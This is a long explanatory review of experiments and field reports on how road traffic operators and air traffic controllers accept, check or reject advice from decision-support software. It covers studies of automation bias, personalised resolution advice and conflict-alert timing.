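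He offers several explanations for the weaker students' results. One is a problem known from radiology, where doctors who find one abnormality on an X-ray sometimes stop looking and miss another. Students who had confirmed that the suggestion fitted the graph may similarly have felt they had finished checking. Another is the two-person decision model described earlier, in which a much less reliable partner lowers the pair's performance. This fits less well, because the same students did well on the other three kinds of trial with the same unreliable computer.

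Some students may also have forgotten half of the rule, or never taken it in. Anyone who checked only whether the suggestion fitted the graph would have got every trial right except those 8, and scored 75%. Participants got no feedback on their performance, so they had no chance to discover the mistake.

If the students understood the rule, this was automation bias, because information on the screen showed that they should not accept the advice. The bias was limited, though, because they did check the computer's reasoning but missed that it might have used the wrong data. A real operator could make the same mistake by accepting a sensible diversion plan for the wrong junction.

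### Does it matter who answers first?

In the next experiment, Morar and Baber varied the reliability of a computer's advice. The computer suggested ramp rates to 23 students, 19 of whom completed enough of the task for analysis. The advice was 25% reliable in half of the 128 trials and 81% reliable in the other half. As before, it could fail because it did not fit the graph or because the panels showed different ramps. Participants were never told how reliable the advice was or whether their own answers were right.

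The researchers also varied when participants saw the computer's suggestion, showing it either from the start or only after they had answered. In half of the trials, participants also had to select a reason for their answer, and the computer gave a reason for its own. At the end of each trial, participants chose whether to submit their own answer or the computer's.

Average accuracy was 90% with the poor advice and 94% with the better advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Scores varied about twice as much with the poor advice, so a few people may have coped badly with it.

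Participants took longer to decide when they had to give a reason (a median of 9.5 seconds, against 6.0 without one), and they were no more accurate. Morar had expected the extra step to make them think more carefully. With the better advice, accuracy fell slightly. The clearest drop came when the computer's suggestion was visible from the start, where median accuracy fell from 100% to 94%, or one extra mistake in 16 trials. Some participants said afterwards that they had treated the form for giving reasons as a separate task. The computer's reasons always appeared in the trials where participants had to give their own, so the experiment cannot show whether reading the computer's reasons would have helped on its own.

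The order of answering had no significant effect on accuracy, time or agreement with the computer, according to the statistical tests in the thesis. Morar and Baber (2017) had earlier reported, in the summary of their conference paper on this experiment, *Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management*, that order did affect performance. They may have meant the drop in accuracy just described, which was clear only when the computer answered first.

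#### Did people accept wrong advice?

The conference paper also says that people with the more reliable computer "tended to accept the automation suggestion (even if this was incorrect)". The main evidence is *match*, Morar's term for the share of trials in which a participant gave the same answer as the computer. Median match was 25% when the computer was 25% reliable and 81.25% when it was 81.25% reliable.

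But a participant who never made a mistake would produce exactly those figures, by agreeing with the computer only when it was right. Morar acknowledges this, and points instead to the quarter of results with the highest match, which were above 85% with the better advice. That is only slightly higher, and a perfect participant could also exceed 85% because Morar removed unusually slow answers, about one in nine, before the analysis. Each block of 16 trials with this computer had 13 good suggestions and 3 bad ones. If the only answer removed from a block was to a bad suggestion, a perfect participant would match the computer on 13 of the remaining 15 trials, or 87%.

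A stronger test comes from the half of the trials in which participants answered before the computer's suggestion appeared, so they could not have copied it. They matched it about as often as participants who could see it. Most of the agreement must therefore have come from the participants and the computer both being right.

In both reliability conditions, the median participant submitted their own answer as the final choice in 100% of trials. However, participants chose the computer's answer somewhat more often when it was more reliable, so they had noticed the difference without any feedback. They were also a little more likely to choose it when it matched their own. Morar suggests they may have wanted to share responsibility with the computer, but the choice has no practical effect when the two answers are identical.

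Some of the students probably accepted some wrong advice. But their average accuracy was 94%, or about one mistake per 16 trials. Even if every mistake came from accepting a wrong suggestion, they accepted at most about a third of the wrong suggestions. People who can get more than 90% of the answers right on their own have little reason to follow a computer that gets 81% right.

### A screen that saves time

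An operator with less time to check may depend more on the advice, so the screen layout could matter. In the last of the three experiments, Morar tested two layouts on 24 people aged 22 to 29, none of whom had worked in traffic management.

Participants dealt with congestion on the main road, which required a low rate at the nearest ramp, and long queues on ramps, which required a high one. They had to identify the event, check the current rate, and decide whether to raise it, lower it or leave it alone. They could consult a table of the correct responses throughout. The computer's suggestions were right in 20%, 50% or 80% of trials, and each participant did ten trials at each accuracy level with each layout.

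One layout used separate windows, with congestion on a map, ramp data in bars underneath, and camera pictures only on request. The other put the bars beside the relevant ramp on a road diagram and showed the right camera picture automatically.

The combined layout cut the median time per decision from 14.3 seconds to 10.1. Participants opened the list of possible answers after 2.6 seconds instead of 7.1, but then took about a second longer to choose one, perhaps because they were still checking. They also rated the combined layout easier to use, giving it an average of 69 out of 100 against 49.

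Median accuracy was 95% with separate windows and 90% with the combined layout, but the difference was not significant. The computer's reliability made no significant difference with separate windows, but with the combined layout, median accuracy rose from 85% when the computer was 20% reliable to 95% when it was 80% reliable. Morar suggests that having everything in one place may have led people to trust the computer more and search less.

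That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. An effect can be significant with one layout and not the other even if it is about the same size in both, and Morar does not report a direct comparison. He also proposes using separate windows when reliability is low, but a control room that knew its tool was unreliable at a given moment would do better to stop showing the advice.

Match was again close to reliability at every level. This time Morar answers the objection that participants would produce the same result by answering correctly. He points out that they were not always correct. If all their mistakes at the 20% level had been rejections of good advice, match would have been only about 4%, but it was 24%.

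A fairer comparison is with people who ignore the advice. Suppose someone works out every answer alone and is right 84% of the time, the average accuracy at the 20% level. They will agree with the computer in 84% of the trials in which it is right. When it is wrong, they will also be wrong 16% of the time, but because there are two possible wrong answers, they will give the same one as the computer in only about 8% of those trials. The last column of the table applies this calculation to all three levels.

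| Reliability of the advice | Average accuracy | Average match | Match if everyone ignored the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 24% | 23% |
| 50% | 86% | 49% | 47% |
| 80% | 92% | 78% | 74% |

People's decisions matched the advice at a rate never more than four points above what would be expected if they hadn't looked at it. The accuracy column is better evidence that they used the advice, because people who ignored it should have been equally accurate at every level.

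At the 80% level, participants can have accepted at most about one in six of the wrong suggestions. Mistakes made up 8% of answers, and match was slightly below 80%, so participants must have rejected good advice slightly more often than they accepted bad advice. Accepted bad advice can therefore account for at most about 3 of the 8 percentage points. This assumes that the slow answers Morar removed had about the same mix of good and bad advice as the rest.

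### How far do the student results apply to professionals?

Only three professionals took part in these experiments, all in the one with the four panels. All three ranked in the top six of the 19 people analysed. If professionals were no better than students, this would happen by chance about one time in 50, so the difference is probably real, but three people are too few to show how large it is.

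Their advantage may have come from the habit of confirming where an event is before acting on it. An operator who has once sent a patrol to the wrong exit is likely to check the location next time. If this habit explains the advantage, professionals would be less prone than students to the most striking error in these experiments. The advantage cannot have come from practice at setting ramp rates, since operators in Grenoble did not set them. Morar left professionals out of the comparison of layouts because they were hard to recruit and would have needed training for the task anyway.

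The table of correct responses was realistic, since operators told the researchers that their own procedures for taking action left little room for variation. But the students had all the evidence they needed on one screen and could work out the answer in a few seconds. An operator deciding whether to divert traffic through a town can't do that. This matters because people have most reason to rely on a tool when they cannot easily check it, and these experiments hardly tested that situation.

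A control room would also be unlikely to keep a computer that was right only 20% or 25% of the time, and such frequent errors gave participants plenty of reason to be suspicious. Someone who has seen a tool work well for months might be much less alert to a mismatch between panels than a student who saw a mismatch in every second trial.

Having to give reasons may slow professionals down too. They would probably choose from a list faster once they knew it well, but the form would still take time, and logging was already a large part of the work in Grenoble. Morar suggests automating the form, or keeping it for less urgent events such as planned roadworks, where the operators' reasons could help to train the software.

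### Where the advice comes from in real control rooms

The Federal Highway Administration's *Decision Support for Traffic Management Systems* (2021) covers road control room tools ranging from printed decision trees to software that monitors the roads and proposes a response. An operator's reasons to doubt the advice depend partly on how the tool produces it.

Some tools base their advice on past cases. *Intelligent Decision Support for Traffic Management* (Krishnan, Hodge and Austin, 2010) describes one from the British FREEFLOW project. It detects congestion from live sensor data, searches past records for similar congestion, and retrieves how operators responded. It then scores how much traffic improved after each intervention and recommends the one with the best result. It can also show incidents and equipment faults from those earlier cases as possible causes of the current congestion.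 When the paper appeared, the tool was still in development, and the team had tried an early version only on recorded data from London, with encouraging results.

A recommendation based on precedent is easy to understand, and an operator can check whether today's situation is similar. But traffic may have improved after a past intervention because the rush hour was ending. The tool also learns only from what operators have already tried, so it may repeat their habits. Operators should not treat a recommendation that matches their own judgement as fully independent evidence.

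Other tools work from rules that people have agreed in advance. Such tools are common in *integrated corridor management*, where several agencies run a motorway, the streets beside it and local public transport as one system. When a crash blocks the motorway, the software recommends a *response plan*, which might combine a diversion, new traffic-light timings and messages on signs.

*Dallas Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Demonstration Project* (Miller, Bouattoura and colleagues, 2015) sets out the rules that software used to recommend diversions on a 28-mile stretch of US-75 in Texas. The software recommended a short diversion to the road alongside the motorway if an incident affected at least one lane, motorway traffic was moving below 30 mph, the queue was between half a mile and a mile long, and traffic on the road alongside was still moving faster than 20 mph. Longer queues triggered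 bigger diversions, and the most serious plans added public transport. An operator can check such a rule item by item, but it cannot cover a problem that nobody thought to include. At the time of the report, the project was still assessing whether its traffic predictions were good enough to use in the plans, and did not yet take weather into account.

Before the full launch, the Dallas team had operators handle a typical incident on the real system. The operators had seen the system before, but using it led them to ask for small changes to the screens and the procedure, which the developers made.

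San Diego's system for Interstate 15 added a simulation. The Federal Highway Administration's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program* explains that such a system can combine sign messages, signal timings and ramp rates into plans, simulate their effects, compare them with doing nothing, and show operators a ranked list. San Diego had more than a million possible combinations, though the system considered far fewer. An operator can check the facts behind a simulated plan, such as which lanes are closed, but has no quick way to check the forecast itself.

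### How often do operators refuse a plan?

The Federal Highway Administration says that operators can decline their agency's part of a plan but do not do so very often, though it gives no rate. Its examples of good reasons include a burst water main, a local power cut, and children arriving at or leaving a school on the diversion route. In each case, the operator has information that the software lacks. San Diego's agencies restricted diversions during school arrival and departure times because they were worried about sending traffic past schools. Such restrictions can be built into the software, but a water main may burst on any street, and the operator may hear about it by phone.

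As with SMART, a high acceptance rate alone would not show whether operators trusted the tool too much. Operators in Dallas and San Diego also had less reason to refuse advice, because the agencies had negotiated the plans or the rules beforehand and removed many of the options that an operator would have refused.

Operators also had few chances to refuse. In San Diego, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2021) found that the system was not in daily use and that few plans were activated during the evaluation. For Dallas, Miller and colleagues' figures add up to 1,527 events over 14 months of daytime operation, for which the software recommended 319 plans. In the 13 months with a full breakdown, operators could put only 55 of 301 plans into effect, and the other 246 were for information only.

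That is about four usable plans a month, shared among everyone on duty. At that rate, an operator would need years to learn which recommendations to trust. The Dallas figures count what the software recommended, not what operators accepted, so they don't show whether operators followed it too readily.

### Nashville: advice beside automation

According to I-24 MOTION (2023), a newer system on Interstate 24 in Tennessee, between Nashville and Murfreesboro, suggests response plans for operators to approve and is meant to learn from their edits and feedback. Castro and Barbour (2025), in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, say that its recommendations arrive in seconds, compared with minutes for systems that run a detailed simulation. The system can recommend diversions and changes to traffic lights, but changing ramp rates was still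 a planned feature.

The same system also sets variable speed limits, largely on its own. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports 70 million automated decisions in the first year, with little need for anyone to intervene. That is more than two a second, too many for anyone to approve one by one. Operators on this road have to judge some of the system's decisions before they take effect and can only supervise the others.

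The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) reports that crashes were 14% lower when the variable limits were active, and that the average time to clear an incident fell from 333 minutes to 267. Speed warnings were correct 88% of the time, with a false warning rate of 1.6%. Control room technicians gave positive feedback.

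These results are little help in judging the advice. The crash figure concerns the automated speed limits. The comparison of clearance times counts everything from 20 June 2023 as "after", which is when the wider corridor project began operating, but the AI system did not start until 18 September. The project also included new overhead signs, cameras and connected traffic lights. How quickly a crash is cleared also depends on police and tow trucks. To evaluate the advice, Tennessee would have to compare incidents in which technicians followed a recommended plan with similar ones in which they did not.

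Even a good average detection rate can mislead an operator about a particular road. According to the Federal Highway Administration, an AI system in Delaware detected 69% of incidents overall, but 87% on Interstate 95 and only 56% on Delaware Route 1. It did best where there was plenty of roadside equipment and worst at night. An operator who assumed that no alert meant no incident would miss a much larger share of incidents on Route 1 than on Interstate 95.

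Software that learns from operators, as the Nashville system is designed to do, could help with such local differences. But the software needs to record why an operator changed a plan. If an operator refuses a diversion because of a burst water main and the software records only the refusal, it could learn to avoid that route even after the main is repaired. In Morar and Baber's experiment, giving a reason added about three and a half seconds to every decision. If refusals are as rare as the Federal Highway Administration says, asking for a reason only when an operator refuses or edits a plan would take very little of their time.

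## Why do air traffic controllers turn down workable advice?

Morar's students could check a suggested ramp rate against a graph. Air traffic controllers often have no such test for resolution advice, a proposed manoeuvre to keep two aircraft apart, because several manoeuvres would work. A controller can therefore reject safe advice and still keep the aircraft apart. Rejecting it is disuse only if the advice would have been better than what the controller did instead, and researchers have seldom measured that.

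### Several right answers

To resolve a conflict between two aircraft, a controller can turn either of them left or right, change the speed of one, or move one to another height. Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, show how many answers a single conflict can have. For aircraft A and B, the software they tested for the FAA offered six, in this order:

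1. Turn B right by 5 degrees, and two minutes later send it direct to a point on its route.
2. Descend A to 33,000 feet.
3. Descend B to 33,000 feet.
4. Speed B up by 20 knots.
5. Slow A down slightly.
6. Turn B right by 15 degrees, and five minutes later send it direct to another point.

A controller might reasonably prefer the second answer because it takes one instruction instead of two. Another might dislike it because aircraft usually burn more fuel at lower altitudes.

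Controllers have rules of thumb, according to *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022). They usually turn the slower aircraft behind the faster one when paths cross, and turn the faster aircraft around the slower one when it is overtaking. There is no clear best practice for aircraft that meet head-on. The rule for crossing paths also has exceptions, since passing in front sometimes takes a much smaller turn.

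### The MUFASA experiment

Earlier projects had tried to build software that solved conflicts as controllers do, but could not guarantee that it would match any particular controller. In a European project called MUFASA, Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst avoided this problem by recording controllers' own solutions and later showing them to the same controllers as if a computer had produced them. They wanted to test the effect of *strategic conformance*, which is how closely a system's solution and reasoning match the individual operator's. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) gives a full account.

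Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Twelve worked en route traffic, three were finishing their training for it, and one worked in a tower. They averaged only two and a half years' experience. In the first week they solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios, each with one planned conflict among other traffic. All the aircraft flew at the same height, so controllers could solve conflicts only by turning aircraft or changing their speed. Each scenario appeared four times, rotated and with its entry and exit points renamed.

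The same controllers came back in the fourth week. A supposed automated aid proposed a solution to each conflict, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the proposals were the controller's own earlier solutions, though nobody reported recognising them. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict safely but differently, for instance by moving the other aircraft or turning the same one the other way.

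| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Time taken to accept | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Time taken to reject | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The differences in acceptance, agreement and overall response time were all statistically significant. But controllers also rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. *MUFASA 2*, a Delft University of Technology page about the follow-up project there, reports 61 of 256 (23.8%). Westin reports 64 of 256 (25%), which fits the acceptance rate in the table.

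Controllers rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions, but they also rejected 25% of their own. If the same general reluctance applied to both, the mismatch in style explains only about two-fifths of the rejections of colleagues' solutions.

Even that share may be too high. A colleague's solution had to differ from the controller's own, so controllers who had chosen the most popular solution could only be offered a less popular one. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of every conflict favoured some solutions over others. Some of the colleagues' solutions may therefore have been worse, and controllers could have disliked them for that reason, whatever their own style.

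The instructions probably also raised the number of rejections. The researchers told controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. The instructions applied equally to both kinds of advice, so they should not distort the comparison, but they make the 25% a poor guide to how often controllers would refuse their own solutions at work.

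Traffic affected acceptance as much as style did. Controllers accepted 75% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure may not have fully evaluated the advice. They may also have had good reason to take any workable answer when they were busy and to work out their own when they had time. All the advice in the experiment was safe, so the results cannot show whether busy controllers would also have accepted dangerous advice.

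### Why would controllers reject their own solutions?

Controllers may turn down workable advice because they change their minds, distrust machines, or cannot see the reasoning behind the advice. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, proposes these explanations and reports a test of them on 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees.

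#### They change their minds

Each of the 14 controllers solved the same right-angle conflict four times by hand. They were more consistent in their broad strategy than in the details. Seven usually sent the first aircraft they moved behind the other one, four usually sent it in front, and three did each twice. Only three of the 14 consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. The five experienced controllers were each consistent about going in front or behind, though they did not all make the same choice.

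This matters because the MUFASA team had matched solutions by which aircraft to move, whether to change its heading or speed, and in which direction. A controller who always sends one aircraft behind the other, but does not mind which, could see a replay of last month's solution and now prefer to send the other aircraft behind. According to Westin and colleagues, some of the replays were also averages of what a controller had done over several attempts, and the controller may never have chosen the average.

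Inconsistency could explain all the rejections only if controllers changed their minds more than half the time. Suppose they accepted every replay that matched what they would have done that day, and accepted the rest as often as they accepted a colleague's solution. Overall acceptance would then be 75% if about 42% of the replays matched. Controllers seem unlikely to change their broad strategy that often, but they could plausibly change their exact choice of aircraft and direction.

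#### They distrust machines

In some runs, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that the advice came from another controller, and in others that it came from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, which left almost no rejections to explain. Some said they had accepted advice they did not agree with.

Afterwards, the controllers rated the "human" solutions as somewhat safer and more efficient, and closer to what they would have done themselves, although the solutions from both sources were the same. Controllers may therefore be mildly prejudiced against machines, but the experiment was far too small to show whether this ever causes them to reject advice. The 95% acceptance rate is so far above the rate at Shannon that local habits, or small differences in the task, may matter more than anything the researchers varied.

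#### They cannot see the reasoning

The nine trainees used two versions of a display called the solution space diagram. When a controller selects an aircraft, the diagram marks the headings that would lead to a conflict. The simpler version showed those headings only for the aircraft's current speed. The fuller version showed them for every speed the aircraft could fly, as triangles whose shape also gave a clue to where the conflicting aircraft was.

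The trainees said the triangles made the reasoning behind a solution much easier to understand, but they accepted the same share of the advice with both displays. They accepted 26 of 36 proposals: 14 of the 18 that matched their own style and 12 of the 18 that did not. That difference could easily be chance. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016) also describes the effect of matching as not significant, but it covers the same nine trainees, so the two publications should not count as separate evidence.

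Both displays showed what was possible, but not why the software had picked one solution over another. A controller who can see more possibilities may also find more alternatives to the advice. The trainees tended to change aircraft speeds more often with the triangles, so advice copied from what they had done with the simpler display may no longer have matched their style.

The follow-up found some support for only one of the three explanations, that controllers change their minds. That support is indirect, because the inconsistency was found in Swedish controllers and the rejections had happened in Ireland. The experiment on distrust was inconclusive, and the one on displays ruled out at most a large effect of one kind of picture.

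### MAHALO: personal, average or optimised advice

A later European project, MAHALO, replaced the replays with machine learning. Its controllers were also far more experienced, averaging 21 years in the job in Italy and 17 in Sweden. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) reports 34 participants and analyses 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The project's guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), give the total as 35 in one place and 36 in another.

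The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and gave them three kinds of advice on conflicts. Personal advice imitated the individual controller, group advice imitated the controllers as a whole, and optimised advice was designed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, regardless of the controllers' habits.

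Each kind came with three levels of explanation: a line showing the proposed heading, that line plus a solution space diagram, or both plus a short text that included how far apart the aircraft would pass. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two conflicts, one with paths crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees.

Controllers could accept the advice unchanged, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude instead. Only the Swedish group could reject the advice outright and work with the other aircraft. MAHALO therefore measures acceptance on a scale from no change to a large change, so its results cannot be compared directly with MUFASA's 75%.

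| Conflict | Highest agreement | What controllers tended to do | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimised | Accepted optimised advice as given and nudged the rest | No significant difference |
| Italy, 134° | No overall difference | No significant difference | Rose as advice became less personal |
| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimised | Accepted personal advice as given, often nudged optimised advice, and nudged or reversed group advice | No significant difference |
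| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group | Accepted personal and group advice as given, and often nudged or reversed optimised advice | No significant difference |

Controllers did not prefer the same kind of advice in every conflict. Personal advice was among the favourites in both Swedish conflicts, but in the first Italian one the controllers preferred advice that took no account of them. The effect on workload appeared in only one of the four conflicts, and even there the researchers found no significant difference between any two kinds of advice.

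One reason for the mixed results is that the personal advice did not closely match how each controller worked. The team had planned to train a separate model on each controller, but six solutions to each conflict were too few. They instead built the personal advice from any patterns they could find in those six, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much room they left. In the first Italian conflict, controllers who saw only the heading line rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice.

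"Optimised" also meant different things in the two countries. The Italian version came early and turned the aircraft by only about 15 degrees, with a target of roughly 7 nautical miles between the two aircraft as they passed, a little above the usual minimum of 5. The Swedish version came more than a minute later, with a target of about 10.5 miles. A controller could therefore like the Italian version and dislike the Swedish one without having any general view of optimised advice.

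#### What explanation did

The amount of explanation had no significant effect on its own. The researchers had expected more explanation to make advice more acceptable, but where there was a pattern, fuller explanations tended to go with lower acceptance. In the second Italian conflict, agreement with personal and optimised advice fell as the explanation became fuller, while agreement with group advice rose.

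Westin and colleagues think this is related to the distance between aircraft. The text told controllers the software's target distance, so they could see at once whether they would have left more room or less. To check this, the researchers divided the controllers by whether their usual distance was close to the optimised target or further from it. The first group mostly responded better to the optimised advice.

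The evidence for this is weak. Seven measures, two conflicts, two countries and three levels of explanation allow 84 comparisons between the groups. Eleven were significant, but chance alone would produce about four, and one of the eleven was in the wrong direction. Some of the differences are probably real, but the individual results are unreliable.

The team's conclusion about explanation is still sensible. An explanation should help a controller decide whether the advice suits the situation, and sometimes the right decision is to refuse it. A designer who judges explanations by whether they increase acceptance will favour persuasive ones.

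### Should the advice copy the controller?

In MUFASA, controllers accepted advice 18 percentage points more often, and decided about a second faster, when it matched their own style. The time saving is small, but a controller who keeps rejecting a tool's proposals has to read each one and still solve the conflict, and may eventually stop looking at them. Westin thinks personalised advice may be most useful when a tool is new and controllers have not yet learned whether to trust it.

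However, advice that copies a controller also copies the controller's weaknesses. Someone who habitually leaves too little room between aircraft, or sends them on long detours, would receive advice to keep doing so. Cocchioni and colleagues warn that imitation could make the whole system less efficient. They recommend testing personal advice against objective targets and say that imitation should not be the main aim.

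A tool that copied the controller perfectly would also add nothing to the decision, because it would make the same errors. It could still save effort, but its advice would only look like a second opinion.

Another difficulty is that controllers often work in pairs and hand their traffic over to each other, so they need to understand what a colleague has set up. Training deliberately makes their methods more alike, and software that reinforced individual habits would undermine that training.

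Westin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a new tool starts by imitating the controller and gradually moves towards better solutions as trust develops. This might work, but controllers would trust the tool because it resembles them, which is not evidence that its later advice will be good. Westin's thesis acknowledges the ethical problem that personalised systems can win acceptance regardless of how well they perform. Controllers should at least know that the tool is changing.

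Personalising only the choices where several answers are about equally good would be safer. Cocchioni and colleagues propose doing this for the distance at which aircraft pass. A controller who prefers 8 miles to 6 could get solutions with that margin, though flights would be slightly longer. The software would still look for conflicts and check its solutions the same way for everyone.

### Advice that competes with a plan

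Timing may matter as much as style. IJtsma and colleagues built a system that intervened only after the controller made a poor decision, which they defined as one that created a new conflict when a better option was available. It then offered solutions for the next 30 seconds. If the controller neither accepted nor rejected a solution within 15 seconds, the system carried it out, so it could act as well as advise.

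The participants were 18 students and staff from TU Delft who had studied air traffic control, and the researchers left out two who performed much worse than the rest. No professional controllers took part. Each person handled the same 15 minutes of traffic four times, once without advice and once each with a system that stepped in after one, two or three poor decisions.

Participants accepted about 85% of the advice. With the most sensitive setting, they created an average of eight new conflicts per run, fewer than with less help or none. The software created three when it controlled the traffic alone. The researchers attribute most of that difference to rejected advice. The only case in which two aircraft came too close also followed a rejection. Unlike MUFASA, this experiment gives some evidence that rejecting advice did harm.

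But some of those new conflicts were deliberate. Participants would put two aircraft on converging paths to solve an immediate problem, intending to turn one of them again later. The software treated every instruction as final, so it offered to fix conflicts they already meant to fix. One participant mentioned having "another plan in my head". Participants rated their frustration and effort higher when the system stepped in more often, and their overall workload did not fall significantly.

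Professionals probably plan further ahead than students, so the same system might annoy them more, though it might also give advice less often because they would make fewer poor decisions. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving advice before the operator decides what to do, which is impossible for a system triggered by the operator's mistakes.

In the FAA test, controllers chose when to see the software's solutions, which appeared when they opened a menu to give an aircraft a new height, heading or speed. Hah and colleagues tested the software with 12 working controllers on two high-altitude sectors of the Kansas City centre that none of them normally worked. In each 50-minute run, traffic rose from about a third of the sectors' alert level to 150% of it. The controllers worked in pairs, with one in charge of the radar display and an associate helping to plan. They had the software at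 both positions, only at the associate's, or at neither.

All 12 controllers rated the software useful. They had fewer short-term conflict alerts when they used it, which suggests they were solving problems earlier. But it did not change their workload or the time and distance that aircraft flew. The researchers note that workload ratings fell faster from day to day with the software than without it, and assume that a longer trial would have shown a benefit. That is a guess, though the controllers did say they had not had enough training.

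They also had good reason to turn down some advice. Aircraft heading in opposite directions normally cruise at different sets of heights. Every controller knows this rule, but the software did not give it enough weight and sometimes ranked a height from the wrong set as the best solution. Controllers ignored that height and chose another, which took extra time.

Some of the 12 controllers in the FAA group said the tool was less useful when they were very busy, but at Shannon, busy controllers accepted more advice. The effort involved may explain the difference. The Shannon controllers got one proposal and two buttons, while most of the FAA group complained of too much information and too many steps.

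### Which decisions controllers want to keep

Some refusals may have little to do with the quality of the advice. For *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) interviewed 20 controllers at one central European organisation. The controllers most often said they were motivated by radar work, including finding and solving conflicts, and most often disliked having no traffic. They wanted automation to take over boring, standardised tasks and leave them the conflicts. Resolution advice does roughly the reverse, which could help explain why the Shannon controllers refused more of it when they had time to solve the conflict themselves.

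All 20 controllers also said that automation could not do their core tasks better than people. Bekier and his co-authors admit that the question was leading. The answers are also 15 years old, and are better evidence of their attitudes at the time than of what software can do now.

In his doctoral thesis, *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, Bekier looked for a "tipping point" in controllers' willingness to accept automation as it increased from none to full. Their willingness dropped when the decision passed from them to the machine. Trust and job satisfaction, the usual explanations, accounted for only 4 to 7% of the variation in willingness. People who were not controllers had the same tipping point, so professional pride cannot fully explain it.

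MUFASA did not show the same drop in behaviour. In half of the conditions, advice lapsed after 15 seconds unless the controller approved it, and in the other half it took effect unless the controller refused it, but MUFASA found no difference between the two. However, the controllers usually answered within five or six seconds, so they rarely experienced what happened when they did nothing. They also kept a veto throughout, and may have felt that the decision was still theirs.

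Experience with automation does not necessarily make people more willing to let it make decisions. In *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure* (2016), 40 people trained on a computer-based air traffic control task, then did one exercise with automation and one without. They were less willing to accept high levels of automation after working with it. Two exercises are a short trial, and a better tool might have had the opposite effect, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that controllers will come to accept a system once they have used it.

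Some of the newest research is about software that would make the decisions itself. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent called Mallard that simulates each possible instruction before giving it, and looks for a solution for every aircraft in the sector at once. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) covers how to assess such agents within a regulated framework. Both deal mainly with whether a machine can do the job safely rather than whether controllers would take its advice.

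Mallard works with routes laid out in advance, so solving a conflict means choosing from a limited set of options instead of any possible heading. If Mallard were used as an adviser and the controller chose from the same options, the two would probably pick the same one more often. When they didn't, the controller could compare the two choices directly.

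## What do false alarms and rare failures do to the use of alerts?

Unlike resolution advice, a conflict alert leaves the controller to work out whether two aircraft really will come too close, how urgent the problem is and what to do. Many alerts need no action, so controllers might learn to ignore them. If the alerting system is very reliable, they might instead stop checking for themselves and miss a rare conflict that it fails to detect.

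### How a conflict alert works

Radar gives the software each aircraft's position and height every few seconds. The software uses these reports to work out the aircraft's speed, direction and rate of climb, and projects its track forward. It raises an alert if two aircraft are projected to be closer than both the sideways and vertical separation limits within a set period, called the look-ahead time.

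Suppose two airliners are flying straight towards each other at the same height, each at 480 knots. The gap between them shrinks by 16 nautical miles a minute. With a limit of 5 miles and a look-ahead time of two minutes, the alert sounds when they are 37 miles apart.

False alerts arise because aircraft do not always continue on their current path. Suppose an aircraft is climbing through 31,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute, and its pilot has agreed to level off at 33,000. Another is crossing at 34,000. The two will stay at least 1,000 feet apart, which is enough, but software that uses the rate of climb without the agreed altitude will predict a conflict in about a minute.

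Small errors also grow with time. If the software misjudges the direction of a 480-knot aircraft by two degrees, its prediction is about half a mile out after two minutes and nearly three miles out after ten. A shorter look-ahead time therefore cuts false alerts but leaves the controller less time to act. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes an eight-week simulation of this trade-off for the displays used around airports. Before that, the agency had no hard data on which to base a change.

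*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), 2026) describes the alert used at Reagan National's tower. Three algorithms run independently. One looks for conflicts on straight paths, one for conflicts involving manoeuvres, and one for aircraft that are already close. Whichever one triggers the alert, the controller gets the same sound, the same flashing "CA" beside both aircraft and the same entry in a list on the screen.

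#### True alerts that nobody needed

An alert can be correct and still be useless. A controller may have seen the conflict and radioed a turn a few seconds earlier, but until the aircraft visibly changes course, the software still predicts a conflict and warns the controller of a problem they already know about.

The NTSB cites a 2007 FAA analysis of 607 conflict alerts from 22 facilities. When controllers acted on a conflict, they had done so before the alert 67% of the time. Controllers did not respond to many of the other alerts, often because the situation resolved itself.

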